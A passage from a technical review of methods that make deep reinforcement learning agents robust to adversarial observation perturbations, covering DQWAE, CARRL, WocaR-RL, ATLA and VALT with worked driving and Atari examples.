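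with $\lambda_1 = 10$ and $\lambda_2 = 1$ in the Atari experiments, and similar settings for driving.

The perturbation follows a variant of FGSM that the researchers found most effective in early trials:

$$\hat s = s + \varepsilon\sqrt{d}\;\frac{\nabla_s J(s)}{\lVert \nabla_s J(s) \rVert_2}.$$

Ordinary FGSM shifts every pixel by the same amount. This version changes the most influential pixels most and limits the total length of the change to $\varepsilon\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of pixel values. During training this length was 0.05 and $d$ was 28,224, so the typical change per pixel was about $0.05/\sqrt{28{,}224} \approx 0.0003$. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about a thirteenth of one grey level in an 8-bit image, although the formula would allow a single pixel to change by 0.05. Because the gradient is divided by its length, every perturbation has its full size, even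 on an empty street where the choice of action hardly matters.

In DQAE, $J$ is the loss of Huang and colleagues, computed from the Q-values. DQWAE computes it from the W-values.

### What the W-network predicts

The W-head learns from almost the same target as the Q-head, with a minimum in place of the maximum:

$$y_W = r + \gamma \min_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

Suppose the car earns a reward of 1, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and the three actions in the next state have Q-values of 8, 2 and 7.5. The Q target is 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2, and the W target is 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. The W target uses the lowest Q-value, and each Q-value is the value of taking an action and then driving well. $W(s,a)$ is therefore the value of taking action $a$ now, taking the worst possible action at the next step, and driving well afterwards.

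The paper's text describes a slightly different value, that of taking the worst action in the current state and the best ones afterward. The Q-head already outputs this value as the lowest Q-value in the current state, which Pattanaik and colleagues use to find their worst action, so no extra network would be necessary. The W-network adds information only because the formula puts the worst action one step later.

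That delay can change which action counts as the worst. Suppose steering left takes the car through a gap between pedestrians, where the three actions available next have Q-values of 8, 2 and 7.5, while going straight leads to a state where all three have a Q-value of 5.

| Action now | Next Q-values | Q target | W target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 8, 2, 7.5 | 8.2 | 2.8 |
| Straight | 5, 5, 5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

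Steering left has a much higher Q-value than the alternative but a lower W-value, because a mistake in the gap would have serious consequences. An attack designed to choose the action with the lowest W-value would try to make this car steer left, which is what a good driver would do anyway. The W-network measures how vulnerable an action leaves the car to a later error, so its ranking of actions only sometimes matches the Q-value ranking.

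Allowing just one mistake makes $W$ more useful for identifying dangerous situations than a fully pessimistic recursion would. If the target contained the lowest W-value of the next state instead of the lowest Q-value, $W$ would describe a car that always chooses the worst action. In the pedestrian task, such a car leaves the street or hits someone within a few steps from almost any starting point, so $W$ would be low nearly everywhere.

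The minimum also covers every action, including those that no permitted perturbation could make the policy choose, such as going straight in the pedestrian example with a budget of 0.05. Later worst-case critics take the minimum only over actions that the attacker could make the policy choose.

### The training loop

Driving and learning alternate as in any DQN, and each update of the network goes through the following steps.

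1. The program draws a stored transition $(s,a,r,s')$ at random and computes the Q-head's loss.
2. It draws another transition independently and computes the W-head's loss.
3. It finds the action with the lowest W-value and computes $J$ from the W-values.
4. It adds the scaled gradient of $J$ to the image.
5. It sends the perturbed image through the encoder and the reconstruction head, and compares the output with the clean image.

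The program sums these losses over a small batch of transitions and updates the encoder and all the heads together. It uses the target network to compute the attack's gradient as well as the value targets, so the perturbations don't change abruptly after every update.

After training, the car needs only the encoder and the Q-head, so each decision takes the same amount of computation as in a plain DQN. *Ignore the noise* (2018) proposed cleaning attacked images before they enter the policy network. Such a filter has to process every frame while the car is driving, and it passes any mistakes in the filtered image to the policy.

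Leaving the attack out while the car drives also limits what the car can learn. Its stored experience contains no situation in which a false image misled it, and it solves an ordinary decision process with reliable observations. The training therefore doesn't teach it to leave pedestrians more room when the camera is unreliable. Ohashi and colleagues chose this design to avoid the loss of performance on clean inputs that they attribute to methods that solve a process with noisy inputs.

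### The sign in the attack formula

The stated aim of the W-network is to produce noise that leads the policy to the worst action. The published equations do the opposite. The loss is

$$J(s) = -\log \frac{\exp W(s,a_w)}{\sum_a \exp W(s,a)} ,$$

where $a_w$ is the action with the lowest W-value. It grows as the share of $a_w$ shrinks, and the attack adds the gradient of $J$ to the image, so it makes that share smaller.

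Kurakin and colleagues explain that, for image classifiers, adding the gradient of this kind of loss moves an image away from the class used as the label, while subtracting it moves the image towards that class. To make a classifier choose its least likely class, they used that class as the label and subtracted the gradient. The DQWAE formula uses the worst action as the label but adds the gradient.

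The pedestrian example shows the effect, if the W-values respond to $x$ as the predicted values do in the earlier table. The worst action is then "straight", and the slope of $J$ at $x=0$ is about −74. Adding the gradient, with a total step length of 0.1, moves $x$ to −0.1 and changes the values to 10 for left, −4 for straight and 8 for right. Going straight looks even worse than before, and the policy favors swerving left more strongly. Subtracting the gradient moves $x$ to +0.1, and "straight" becomes the top choice.

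A minus sign could be missing from either equation. Subtracting the gradient would fix the attack, and so would computing the probabilities from $-W$, which gives the worst action the highest probability. The second fix fits the paper's term "worst-case control policy" rather well, because such a policy should favour the action with the lowest W-value. The error may be only in the printed equations, and the code used for the experiments may be correct.

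If the code did follow the printed formula, the method could still have worked. A neural network responds almost linearly to very small changes, so an encoder that is insensitive to a slight change in one direction will also tend to be insensitive to the opposite change. The reconstruction head would have trained on harmless images, but these would have been perturbed along the same line in pixel space as the harmful ones. This argument weakens as perturbations grow, and it does not support the explanation that the network learned to avoid its worst actions. The test results do not depend on the sign, since the evaluation attacks use the ordinary loss based on the policy's preferred action.

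### What a clean reconstruction guarantees

None of the three losses compares the Q-values of a clean image with those of its perturbed version. The Q-head trains only on clean images, and the perturbed image affects it only through the encoder. A good reconstruction shows that the reconstruction head can recover the clean image, but the representation may still contain noise. If the reconstruction head does not use one of the 3,136 numbers in the representation, an attack can shift that number without raising $L_{AE}$, even though the Q-head may depend on it heavily.

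A filter can also remove too much. The reconstruction loss sums errors over all pixels, so small objects contribute little to it. A distant pedestrian who covers 20 of the 7,056 pixels in a frame takes up about 0.3% of the picture. An encoder that removed this pedestrian as noise would barely increase $L_{AE}$, but the car could then hit the pedestrian.

Ohashi and colleagues respond that the Q-head's loss penalizes an encoder that drops the pedestrian, because the Q-values then become inaccurate. They tested this in the Atari game Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle. Given the original image, the trained DQWAE network assigned reasonably high values to the three actions that would keep the ball in play and a lower value to moving right, which would miss it. When they erased the ball's few pixels, the values became much worse and the network chose a worse action, so it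 had evidently kept the ball in its representation. This test used one image from one game. The ball in Breakout also matters at nearly every moment, whereas a car may only rarely meet a faint, distant pedestrian during training.

### Seven Atari games

The main experiment used Breakout, Pong, Boxing, Chopper Command, Star Gunner, Qbert and Robotank. It compared five methods, each trained five times on every game for 10 million steps per run. The last column of the table gives the total length of the perturbation in training.

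| Method | Heads | Noise in training | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | Q | none | none |
| Autoencoder with random noise | Q, reconstruction | random | 0.5 |
| DDQN-R | Q | attacks during play | 0.05 |
| DQAE | Q, reconstruction | attacks based on Q | 0.05 |
| DQWAE | Q, reconstruction, W | attacks based on W | 0.05 |

Random noise of length 0.05 was too weak, so the researchers made it ten times as long. DDQN-R is the method of Pattanaik and colleagues without its search over several step lengths, which would have taken too much computation on images. This baseline is weaker than the full method because the omitted search includes the value check, which contributed more to the attack's strength than the gradient did in the original tests.

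For the evaluation, Ohashi and colleagues added noise of increasing strength to the game images and averaged the scores of 10 test games at each strength. They tried random noise, white-box attacks and black-box attacks. The attacker computed its perturbations on a plain DQN in one black-box test and on a network from a separate training run of the method under attack in the other.

DQAE did not significantly outperform the plain DQN or the autoencoder with random noise under any of the three kinds of noise. DQWAE was more robust than the other methods in all seven games, and much more robust in Chopper Command and Star Gunner. Denoising alone thus helped little on Atari, and the gain in robustness came with the W-network.

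DQWAE also played better without noise in every game except Pong, where all methods but DDQN-R reached the maximum of 21 points. In Star Gunner, its clean score was almost twice that of the others. DDQN-R had somewhat lower clean scores than the plain DQN, particularly in Breakout, Chopper Command and Star Gunner. Ohashi and colleagues blame the attacks during play, which disturb the experience DDQN-R learns from.

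DQWAE's better clean scores make its robustness results harder to interpret. If one policy drops from 40,000 on clean images to 20,000 under attack, and another drops from 20,000 to 10,000, the first scores higher in both conditions, but both lose half their score. Chopper Command and Star Gunner show the largest gains under noise, and they are also among the games in which DQWAE learned to play much better, so part of its apparent robustness may come from playing better overall.

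Ohashi and colleagues attribute the improvement to data augmentation, in which the perturbed images give the encoder more varied examples around each stored one. Alternatively, the W-head itself may help by giving the encoder an additional prediction task, since such tasks often speed up learning even when their output isn't used for an attack. The researchers mention that DQWAE did not show the augmentation effect when they replaced its attacks with random noise. This counts against the second explanation because the W-head was still present, but the paper does not include the data.

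They also see the results as a sign of general robustness because the test attacks differ from those in training. DQWAE trains on noise derived from the W-values, whereas the evaluation pushes the policy away from its preferred action. This argument has some merit, especially for the black-box attacks computed on a plain DQN. However, all the gradient attacks in the evaluation take a single step, and none aims for the worst action. The experiments therefore don't show how DQWAE would fare against the worst-action attacks that motivated it, or against attackers as strong as those that broke the policies of Zhang and colleagues.

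### Driving among pedestrians

The researchers built the pedestrian task with the Unity game engine. Besides the bright pedestrians, the camera shows dark moving objects that are irrelevant to the task. The car's score is the number of steps it drives before an accident, up to the limit of 500.

The researchers trained plain DQN, DQAE and DQWAE five times each for 520,000 steps per run, about a nineteenth of the training on each Atari game. Each run covered roughly 7,000 episodes, so the average training episode lasted about 74 steps. This average includes the clumsy driving early in training, but most episodes clearly ended in an accident long before step 500. The researchers then tested the agents under random noise and white-box attacks, averaging the score over 20 episodes at each noise strength.

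Both autoencoder versions withstood both kinds of noise better than the plain DQN and drove further on clean images. DQWAE matched DQAE under random noise and was slightly more robust under the white-box attack. With only five training runs per method, this slight advantage is weak evidence that the W-network helps with driving.

This reverses the pattern from Atari, where the autoencoder alone made no significant difference and the W-network produced the gain. The paper does not explain the reversal, but the number of actions may play a part. Atari games allow up to 18 actions, so pushing a policy away from the best one can lead to many harmless alternatives, and it helps to know which action is worst. The car has only three actions, so the attacks based on Q and W may often produce similar images. The W-values also carry little information on an open stretch of road, where almost any single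 steering error can still be corrected. For example, if the next Q-values are 8.1, 8.0 and 7.9, the Q target is 8.29 and the W target is 8.11.

The driving test did not include an autoencoder with random noise or DDQN-R, so it cannot show that a car needs adversarial noise in training. Random noise might have protected it equally well. The test also did not include black-box attacks.

To see how the protection works, the researchers measured how much an attack of length 0.09, nearly twice the strength used in training, changed the internal representation and Q-values for two camera images. In the first image, several pedestrians are crossing and the car has to steer left or right. In the second, almost all of them have already crossed. In the first, dangerous scene, the plain DQN's representation changed noticeably, its Q-values fell sharply, and it chose a bad action. DQWAE's representation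 changed much less, and its Q-values remained highest for a good action.

This agrees with the idea that the encoder filters out the noise. The stable Q-values matter more here than the stable representation, because two networks can scale their internal numbers differently. If one encoder produces numbers half as large and its Q-head multiplies them by twice as much, the same error looks half as big inside the network but has the same effect on the steering. The comparison also rests on two scenes that the researchers picked as typical.

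Ohashi and colleagues note that their method handles only discrete actions, and that real driving involves larger images, more controls and far more varied situations, some of them rare in any training data. They suggest that off-policy learning would suit recorded data such as the Waymo open dataset, a public collection of sensor recordings from driving. But recordings don't show what the learned policy's own choices would have led to, and the W target depends on the estimated value of the worst action, which drivers, including professional test drivers, seldom take.

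They also distinguish brief sensor errors, which their method addresses, from lasting changes such as heavy rain or snow. A snowstorm alters every frame by far more than a length of 0.05, and in a way that no gradient attack imitates. They suggest that perturbing the internal representation instead of the pixels might handle such changes, but they did not try it.

### From clean pictures to consistent actions

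In *Deep Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Method to Generate Control Policies Robust Against Worst-Case Value Predictions*, Ohashi, Nakanishi and colleagues (2023) regularised the policy's output instead of the representation. They still perturbed images to push the policy towards the worst action, but now required it to give consistent actions for the clean and perturbed images. This closes the gap in the autoencoder's guarantee, because noise that reaches the output raises the loss directly, whichever part of the representation carries it.

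The 2023 paper notes that a naive version of such regularisation can bias the objective that the network learns. In a DQN, any term that acts on the Q-values to keep the action steady competes with the term that makes them accurate.

Suppose the predicted value of going straight is 2 on a clean image, which is correct, and 8 on the perturbed image, which is wrong. A penalty on the squared difference between the two predictions pulls the wrong one down but also pulls the correct one up. If the penalty has the same weight as the ordinary loss and the perturbed prediction stays at 8, the clean prediction settles at 5. Treating the clean prediction as a fixed target stops the penalty from pulling it up directly. But both predictions still come from the same network weights, so correcting one can shift the other.

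The fixed margin in Zhang and colleagues' penalty biases predictions even when the image is clean. If the margin is 1 and the true values are 8 for left and 7.5 for right, accurate predictions violate the margin because they differ by only 0.5. The network can satisfy it by raising the higher prediction and lowering the other. With a squared loss on both actions and a penalty weight of at least 0.5, the predictions settle at 8.25 and 7.25.

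An increase of a quarter of a point leads to a larger error because the raised value enters the targets of earlier states. If the penalty lifts the top value by $b$ in every state, the total error $e$ satisfies $e = b + \gamma e$, so $e = b/(1-\gamma)$. With $b = 0.25$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the error grows to 2.5. The estimate for perfect driving, which is worth 10, would be 12.5.

The error can also change the ranking of actions, because the penalty raises values only in states where the two best actions are nearly tied. Suppose one action leads to a state where the two best actions are worth 8 and 7.5, and another leads to a state where they are worth 8.1 and 5. The second action is better, with a true value of 8.29 against 8.2. But the penalty raises the 8 to 8.25 and leaves the 8.1 alone, so the first action's target becomes 8.425 and the car picks the worse action. A DQN trained with this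 penalty on the game Freeway showed the bias in practice, consistently overestimating its returns over a whole episode.

A margin that shrinks with the gap between the values avoids this conflict. RADIAL-DQN, another regularised version of DQN, sets the margin to half the gap. For values of 8 and 7.5, the margin is 0.25, which accurate predictions on a clean image already satisfy.

The requirement can still be too strict when the perturbation budget is large. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024) trained RADIAL-DQN with increasing budgets and found that its clean performance fell markedly. Independent tests would be useful, because the paper promotes a rival method, CAR-DQN, which kept its clean scores in the same comparison. The result is still plausible, since a large budget can make two situations that call for different actions look alike,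 and a penalty for inconsistency then pushes the policy towards one action for both.

The 2023 paper has versions for DQN and for DDPG, whose continuous output removes one of the limits of the earlier work. In DDPG, the regularisation can apply to the actor's loss and not the critic's. This doesn't directly bias the critic's estimates, but the actor is no longer trained only to maximise return. Suppose the best steering angle is 9° times a pedestrian's position, which ranges from −1 to 1, and the actor steers by $k$ degrees times that position. With the pedestrian at 1, let the loss be the squared steering error plus 40 times the change in angle when the observed position shifts by 0.1. This loss is $(k-9)^2 + 4k$, which is lowest at $k = 7$, so the car swerves by 7° instead of 9° even when the camera works perfectly.

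The 2023 experiments test the DQN version on Atari games and the DDPG version on continuous-control tasks in the physics simulator PyBullet. Neither version was tested on driving, so the experiments do not show whether the continuous method could steer safely among pedestrians. The driving evidence comes from the 2021 system, which had three steering actions and owed most of its robustness to an autoencoder. Both methods choose perturbations by their predicted effect at a single state or shortly after it. By 2025 the group was studying attackers that lower the return over a long horizon, and Nakanishi and colleagues looked for a way to prepare a policy for them without alternating between training the policy and training a second agent.

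## Bounding and learning the value under attack

The W-network's target does not depend on the perturbation budget. To get a pessimistic value that accounts for the budget, one can compute it from a trained network at every decision or train a second critic to predict it.

### A floor under each Q-value

Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, leave the training of a DQN alone and change only the way it picks an action. Their method, CARRL, relies on a simple fact about false observations. If an attacker can move the observation by at most $\varepsilon$, the true one lies within $\varepsilon$ of whatever the car received. The car can therefore look up the lowest value each action has anywhere in that range,

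$$Q_L(\hat s,a)=\min_{s\in B(\hat s)}Q(s,a),$$

and take the action whose lowest value is highest. Verification tools for image classifiers usually stop at a warning that a perturbation could change the decision. A warning is of limited use to a car, which still has to steer somewhere.

Computing this minimum exactly is too slow for driving. The difficulty comes from the network's ReLUs, units that pass on a positive input and output 0 otherwise. CARRL settles for a lower bound. It first sends the range of possible inputs through the network layer by layer, which gives a lowest input $l$ and a highest input $u$ for every unit. If both have the same sign, the unit behaves like a straight line over the whole range. If $l$ is negative and $u$ positive, CARRL encloses the unit's bent response between two parallel lines:

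$$\frac{u}{u-l}\,z \;\le\; \max(0,z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l).$$

Replacing each undecided unit with whichever line makes the final output lower gives a linear function that never exceeds the network's real Q-value. If input $i$ has slope $w_i$ and budget $\varepsilon_i$, the function's minimum is its value at the received observation minus $\sum_i \varepsilon_i |w_i|$, so finding it requires no search.

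For example, a network with one such unit might compute $Q = 2 + 2\max(0, z)$, where $z = 20x - 1$. If the car receives $x = 0.1$ and the budget is 0.1, then $z$ lies between −1 and 3, the lower line is $0.75z$, and the linear function is $0.5 + 30x$. Its value at 0.1 is 3.5, and subtracting 0.1 × 30 leaves a bound of 0.5. The real minimum is 2, so the bound is safe but 1.5 too low. The error arises because at $z = -1$ the line gives −0.75 where the unit outputs 0, and $Q$ doubles that gap.

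In the pedestrian example the predictions are already straight lines, so the bounds are exact. A car that observes $x = 0.1$ has to allow for any value from 0 to 0.2.

| Action | Predicted value at $x = 0.1$ | Lowest value from 0 to 0.2 | Lowest value from −0.1 to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Straight | 8 | 2 | −4 |
| Right | 7 | 6.5 | 7 |

An ordinary DQN would go straight and hit the pedestrian. The CARRL car steers right, which has a true value of 7.5. The last column shows the case without an attack, where the car observes $x = 0$. The car still steers right, although steering left is worth 8, so the defence lowers the value by 0.5 here.

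Everett and colleagues let the defence assume a different perturbation budget from the attacker's. If the car assumed 0.025, it would steer left on the clean image and still never drive straight on under any perturbation up to 0.1. But the guarantee would no longer apply, because the true observation could lie outside the assumed range. For normally distributed sensor errors, they suggest an assumed budget of two standard deviations, which leaves about one reading in twenty outside that range.

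### What the certificate covers

CARRL also computes an upper bound $Q_u$ for each action. Together the two bounds limit how far the chosen action can fall short of the best one in the true state:

$$\max_a Q(s,a) - Q(s,a_{\text{chosen}}) \;\le\; \max_a Q_u(\hat s,a) - Q_l(\hat s,a_{\text{chosen}}).$$

At $x = 0.1$ the upper bounds are 8, 14 and 7.5, so the certificate bounds the loss at 14 − 6.5 = 7.5 points, while the actual loss is half a point. The bound is this loose because, given what the car observes, the true observation could be 0.2, for which the network predicts 14 for going straight.

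But no drive in this example can be worth more than 10. The certificate covers the network's estimates, whether or not they are accurate. If a network had never been trained on pedestrians in dark clothes and gave "straight" a high value over the whole range, CARRL would pick that action and certify it.

Everett and colleagues assume that training has produced the optimal values, but admit that in practice it will only approximate them. If every estimate is within $\alpha$ of the truth, they suggest moving each bound outwards by $\alpha$. This raises the permitted loss by $2\alpha$ but lowers the bounds of all actions equally, so the adjustment never changes which action the car chooses, however unreliable its network is. There is also no obvious way to find $\alpha$ for a network that takes camera images as input.

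The certificate also covers only a single decision. An ordinary Q-value assumes clean observations from the next step on, so an action with a high lower bound can still lead the car into a state where the next attack does great harm. *CROP* (2021) therefore certifies the stability of each action separately from a lower bound on the total reward. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) extends the reward bound to expected utility, which can weight bad outcomes more heavily than good ones.

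### A simulated vehicle, a pole and a ball

The main CARRL experiment is fairly close to driving. A simulated vehicle moves at 1 metre per second towards a goal and chooses among 11 changes of heading, from 30° left to 30° right, while a second agent crosses the area. The vehicle gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −0.25 for a collision. Its small network has two layers of 64 units and receives positions and velocities as numbers. The attack shifts only the other agent's reported position, in the direction that makes the action with the lowest Q-value more likely.

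Assuming a larger error budget reduced collisions, both under this attack and under random noise. The reward also rose up to a budget of about 0.1 metres, but fell sharply beyond about 0.2. At 2 metres the vehicle drove away from the other agent and never reached its goal. Performance drops partly because the bounds get looser as the budget grows. Everett and colleagues also point out that very cautious manoeuvres take the vehicle into states unlike those it trained on, where its Q-values are least reliable.

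Tighter bounds would have changed few decisions at small budgets. For budgets below 0.1, a slower method that solves a full linear program chose the same action as CARRL more than 99% of the time. CARRL needed 1.85 milliseconds per decision on an ordinary processor, and the plain DQN needed 0.30.

On the pole-balancing task, where the maximum reward is 200, an attack of size 0.075 cut the plain DQN's reward to 105, and CARRL with an assumed budget of 0.1 restored it to 200. In Pong, the attack moved the ball down by up to 7 pixels. CARRL ran the network once for every possible ball position and took the minimum, so it needed no relaxation. It recovered much of the lost score, which supports the decision rule on images. It is still unknown how tight the relaxed bounds would be for a camera network, where thousands of pixels can change.

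In all three tasks, the attacker targeted a plain DQN and did not adapt to the defence. An attacker who knew the rule could search for observations at which the lower bounds favour a poor action. The car's only protection against that attacker is the certificate, with the limits described above.

### The actions an attacker can induce

CARRL needs a list of actions to compare and does not look beyond the current attack. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, address both problems during training. Their method, WocaR-RL (worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning), adds a critic $\underline Q$ that predicts the return when an attacker disturbs every observation from the next step on. It learns from the target

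$$y = r + \gamma \min_{a'\in \mathcal A_{\text{adv}}(s',\pi)} \underline Q(s',a'), \qquad \mathcal A_{\text{adv}}(s',\pi)=\{\,\pi(\hat s) : \hat s\in B(s')\,\}.$$

The set $\mathcal A_{\text{adv}}$ contains the actions that a permitted perturbation can make the policy choose. The update, which Liang and colleagues call the worst-attack Bellman operator, replaces $\underline Q(s,a)$ with the expected value of this target.

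Suppose a step earns a reward of 1 and leads to the pedestrian state, where the worst-attack critic gives 8 for left, 2 for straight and 7.5 for right. With a budget of 0.1, perturbations can induce all three actions, and the target is 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. With a budget of 0.05, they cannot induce straight, and the target is 1 + 0.9 × 7.5 = 7.75.

The target includes the critic's own estimate for the next state, so it accounts for attacks at every later step. Repeated exact updates converge to a single solution, which is the policy's worst-case value after a given first action. To see why, suppose two sets of estimates differ by at most 5 points. Their minima over the same actions also differ by at most 5, and multiplying by $\gamma = 0.9$ reduces the difference to at most 4.5. Each further update shrinks this limit by the same factor.

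WocaR-RL also uses relaxation to decide which actions belong in the set. For a DQN, an action counts as inducible if its upper bound exceeds the lower bound of every other action. This test can admit actions that no perturbation can induce. With a budget of 0.03, no perturbation makes the car in the pedestrian example steer right, but "right" still passes because its highest value is 7.65 and the lowest value of "left" is 7.4, even though these values occur at opposite ends of the range. For continuous steering, the set is every angle between a lower and an upper bound on the policy's output, and WocaR-RL searches it for the angle with the lowest value, using 50 steps of gradient descent.

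Adding actions can only lower the minimum, so the exact solution with the enlarged action set is a lower bound on the worst-case value. The trained critic's estimate is not guaranteed to be a lower bound, because the critic learns from driving without attacks and has to extrapolate to actions that only an attack would induce. On two simulated walking robots, its predictions followed the same trend during training as the return under the strongest attack, but on a different scale because the training program normalises rewards. The predictions can guide a policy but shouldn't be used as a measure of its safety.

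### Steering the policy with a pessimistic critic

WocaR-RL adds a loss that shifts the policy towards actions with high worst-attack values:

$$L_{\text{wst}} = -\frac1N\sum_{t}\sum_a \pi(a\mid s_t)\,\underline Q(s_t,a).$$

A weight $\kappa$ balances the worst-case objective against the ordinary one. In the earlier choice between steering left through a gap between pedestrians and going straight, the ordinary values are 8.2 and 5.5, respectively. With a budget of 0.1, the worst-attack values are 2.8 and 5.5. With equal weight on both kinds of value, the two actions tie at 5.5, and any more weight on the worst case makes the car go straight. With a budget of 0.05, the worst-attack value of steering left is 7.75, and the car drives through the gap at any weight.

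The DQN version trains a separate network on such a weighted average. The printed formula weights the ordinary value by $\kappa$, but the text describes a higher $\kappa$ as more cautious, so the two weights are probably swapped.

The loss leaves out an attack on the current image. $\underline Q(s,a)$ is the value of an action the car really carries out, and $L_{\text{wst}}$ averages it over the actions the policy chooses on clean observations. Nothing in it stops a perturbation from turning "left" into "straight" now. For that, WocaR-RL uses the penalty of Zhang and colleagues on changes in the policy's output, multiplied by a weight for each state:

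$$w(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a).$$

In the pedestrian state the weight is 8 − 2 = 6. On an open road with values of 8.1, 8.0 and 7.9 it is 0.2, so training weights a steady choice thirty times as heavily near the pedestrian. But the weight does not depend on the attack budget. In the pedestrian state it is still 6 with a budget of 0.05, even though an attack could then lower the car's value by only half a point.

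On four simulated robots, leaving out either the weight or the whole penalty made the policies less robust. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) give a theoretical reason in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*. They prove that the gap between clean and worst-case return is at most a scaled version of the WocaR loss plus a penalty on changes in the policy's output. Their theorem gives no bound without the penalty term.

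### Compared with a learned attacker

The main alternative is to train against an opponent that learns. ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries), from the 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues, holds the policy fixed while a second network learns to lower its return, then holds that attacker fixed while the policy trains against it, and repeats. The attacker must output a complete false state, which is 111 numbers for the four-legged Ant. PA-ATLA, from *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, replaces this attacker with PA-AD, which selects an action for the policy to take and then uses a gradient attack to search for an observation that induces it.

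Liang and colleagues trained all these methods themselves with PPO and report the median-performing agent out of 30. The table gives the average return without an attack and the lowest average return under five kinds of perturbation: random noise, MAD, robust Sarsa and the two trained attackers.

| Task and budget | Return | Plain PPO | Action penalty | ATLA | PA-ATLA | WocaR-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
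| Hopper, 0.075 | clean | 3,167 | 3,705 | 3,291 | 3,449 | 3,616 |
| | lowest | 160 | 856 | 1,232 | 1,529 | 2,390 |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | clean | 4,472 | 4,487 | 3,842 | 4,178 | 4,156 |
| | lowest | 804 | 1,042 | 1,224 | 2,248 | 2,722 |
| Half-Cheetah, 0.15 | clean | 7,117 | 3,632 | 6,157 | 6,289 | 6,032 |
| | lowest | −660 | 2,512 | 2,576 | 3,840 | 4,269 |
| Ant, 0.15 | clean | 5,687 | 4,292 | 5,359 | 5,469 | 5,596 |
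| | lowest | −2,580 | −1,296 | 220 | 2,986 | 3,164 |

WocaR-RL has the highest worst result on every robot. Its lead over PA-ATLA is 56% on Hopper but only 6% on Ant, where returns vary by more than that from episode to episode.

The difference in training required is clearer. On Hopper, WocaR-RL took 2 million simulation steps and 2.3 hours, while both ATLA methods took 5 million steps and more than 5 hours. On Ant, WocaR-RL took 7.5 million steps and 8.7 hours, while the ATLA methods took 10 million steps and more than 12 hours. (Elsewhere the paper gives about 4 hours for WocaR-RL on Ant and at least 7 for the ATLA methods, so the hours are rough.) When PA-ATLA also stopped after 7.5 million steps on Ant, its lowest return was 1,765, and WocaR-RL's lead grew from 6% to 79%.

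Training against one attacker can also produce a policy that is robust mainly to that attacker. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* raises this concern about ATLA, and the results of Liang and colleagues support it. On Walker2d, the ATLA policy scored 3,663 against the kind of attacker it had trained with but 1,224 against PA-AD. On Hopper, the PA-ATLA policy, which had trained against PA-AD, scored 2,521 against PA-AD but 1,529 against ATLA's attacker. WocaR-RL has no training opponent to overfit to, and on Hopper it scored 2,579 against PA-AD and 2,390 against ATLA's attacker.

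These lowest returns still depend on how thoroughly the researchers searched for an attack. Liang and colleagues trained 100 attackers of each learned kind for every policy. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) found that the settings that make an attacker strong against one policy often fail against another. They used 2,328 learned attackers per policy.

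WocaR-RL also improved on earlier defences in four Atari games, but attacks still lowered some of its scores severely. In RoadRunner, with a budget of 3/255, its DQN version scored 44,156 on clean images and 8,239 under PA-AD. Under the same attack, the policy with Zhang and colleagues' penalty scored 5,516 and RADIAL-DQN scored 1,290. None of the WocaR-RL experiments involved driving.

Advis, a newer method from the importance-sampling paper, does not need the extra critic. It uses the bounds on the policy's output to calculate how likely each recorded action would have been under attack, then reweights the recorded returns. An action that an attack would make twice as likely counts double. The weights multiply along a drive, so ten such actions in a row get a weight of 1,024, and a few recordings could dominate the estimate. Advis therefore works with short stretches and raises the budget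 gradually during training. In their own tests on simulated robots, Andam and colleagues report better worst-case returns than existing methods.

### The price of caution

On Half-Cheetah, WocaR-RL's clean return was 15% lower than plain PPO's, and using the action penalty alone lowered it by almost half. Robustness doesn't always reduce clean return, since every robust method on Hopper beat plain PPO even without an attack. Within WocaR-RL, however, the two trade off fairly directly. Liang and colleagues trained policies with 40 values of $\kappa$ on three of the robots and found that putting more weight on the worst case raised the return under attack and lowered the clean return.

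Choosing the weight usually takes a series of trial runs. In their paper on regularisation, Andam and colleagues propose setting a minimum for the worst-case return instead and letting training adjust the weight. The weight rises while the policy is below the minimum and falls once the policy meets it. Someone still has to choose the minimum, and the method can only use an approximate bound to check whether the policy meets it.

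Whether caution is worthwhile also depends on how often attacks happen, which neither CARRL nor WocaR-RL takes into account. In the example with the gap, going straight is worth 5.5 with or without an attack, while steering left is worth 8.2 without an attack and 2.8 with one. Going straight is therefore better on average only if attacks occur more than half the time. If a heavier collision penalty lowered the value of steering left under attack to −50, going straight would be better on average from an attack rate of just under 5%. Another way to reduce excessive caution is to train the policy to minimise regret, the shortfall against the best choice in hindsight.

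## Using the agent's own critic as the attacker

ATLA alternates between training the policy and training its attacker. Each needs its own experience in the simulator, which roughly doubles the number of simulation steps. In tests by Nakanishi and colleagues, plain PPO took 5 million steps on most tasks and ATLA took 10 million.

PPO collects fresh experience for every update. Off-policy methods need fewer steps because they reuse old experience, but an attacker's old experience soon goes out of date. Suppose the attacker once showed the car the false image with $x = 0.1$, and the car drove straight into the pedestrian. If the car has since learned to swerve right when it sees that image, the stored record no longer reflects what the image does. Nakanishi and colleagues see this mutual dependency between attacker and car as the obstacle that has held back off-policy methods.

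The policy's own records stay valid because going straight in that state leads to a collision, whatever image made the car do it. A critic trained on such records can therefore evaluate a new attack without trying it in the simulator, as in the corrected critic attack. Nakanishi and colleagues built VALT (virtual alternative training) on this idea. They add it to soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy method whose actor outputs a probability distribution over actions and gets a bonus for keeping its choices random. The formulas below leave out that bonus.

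### The same value with the sign reversed

Let $A(s,\hat s)$ be the attacker's value for showing the false observation $\hat s$ when the true state is $s$. Every reward the policy earns counts as a loss of the same size for the attacker, so

$$A(s,\hat s) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)}\big[Q(s,a)\big].$$

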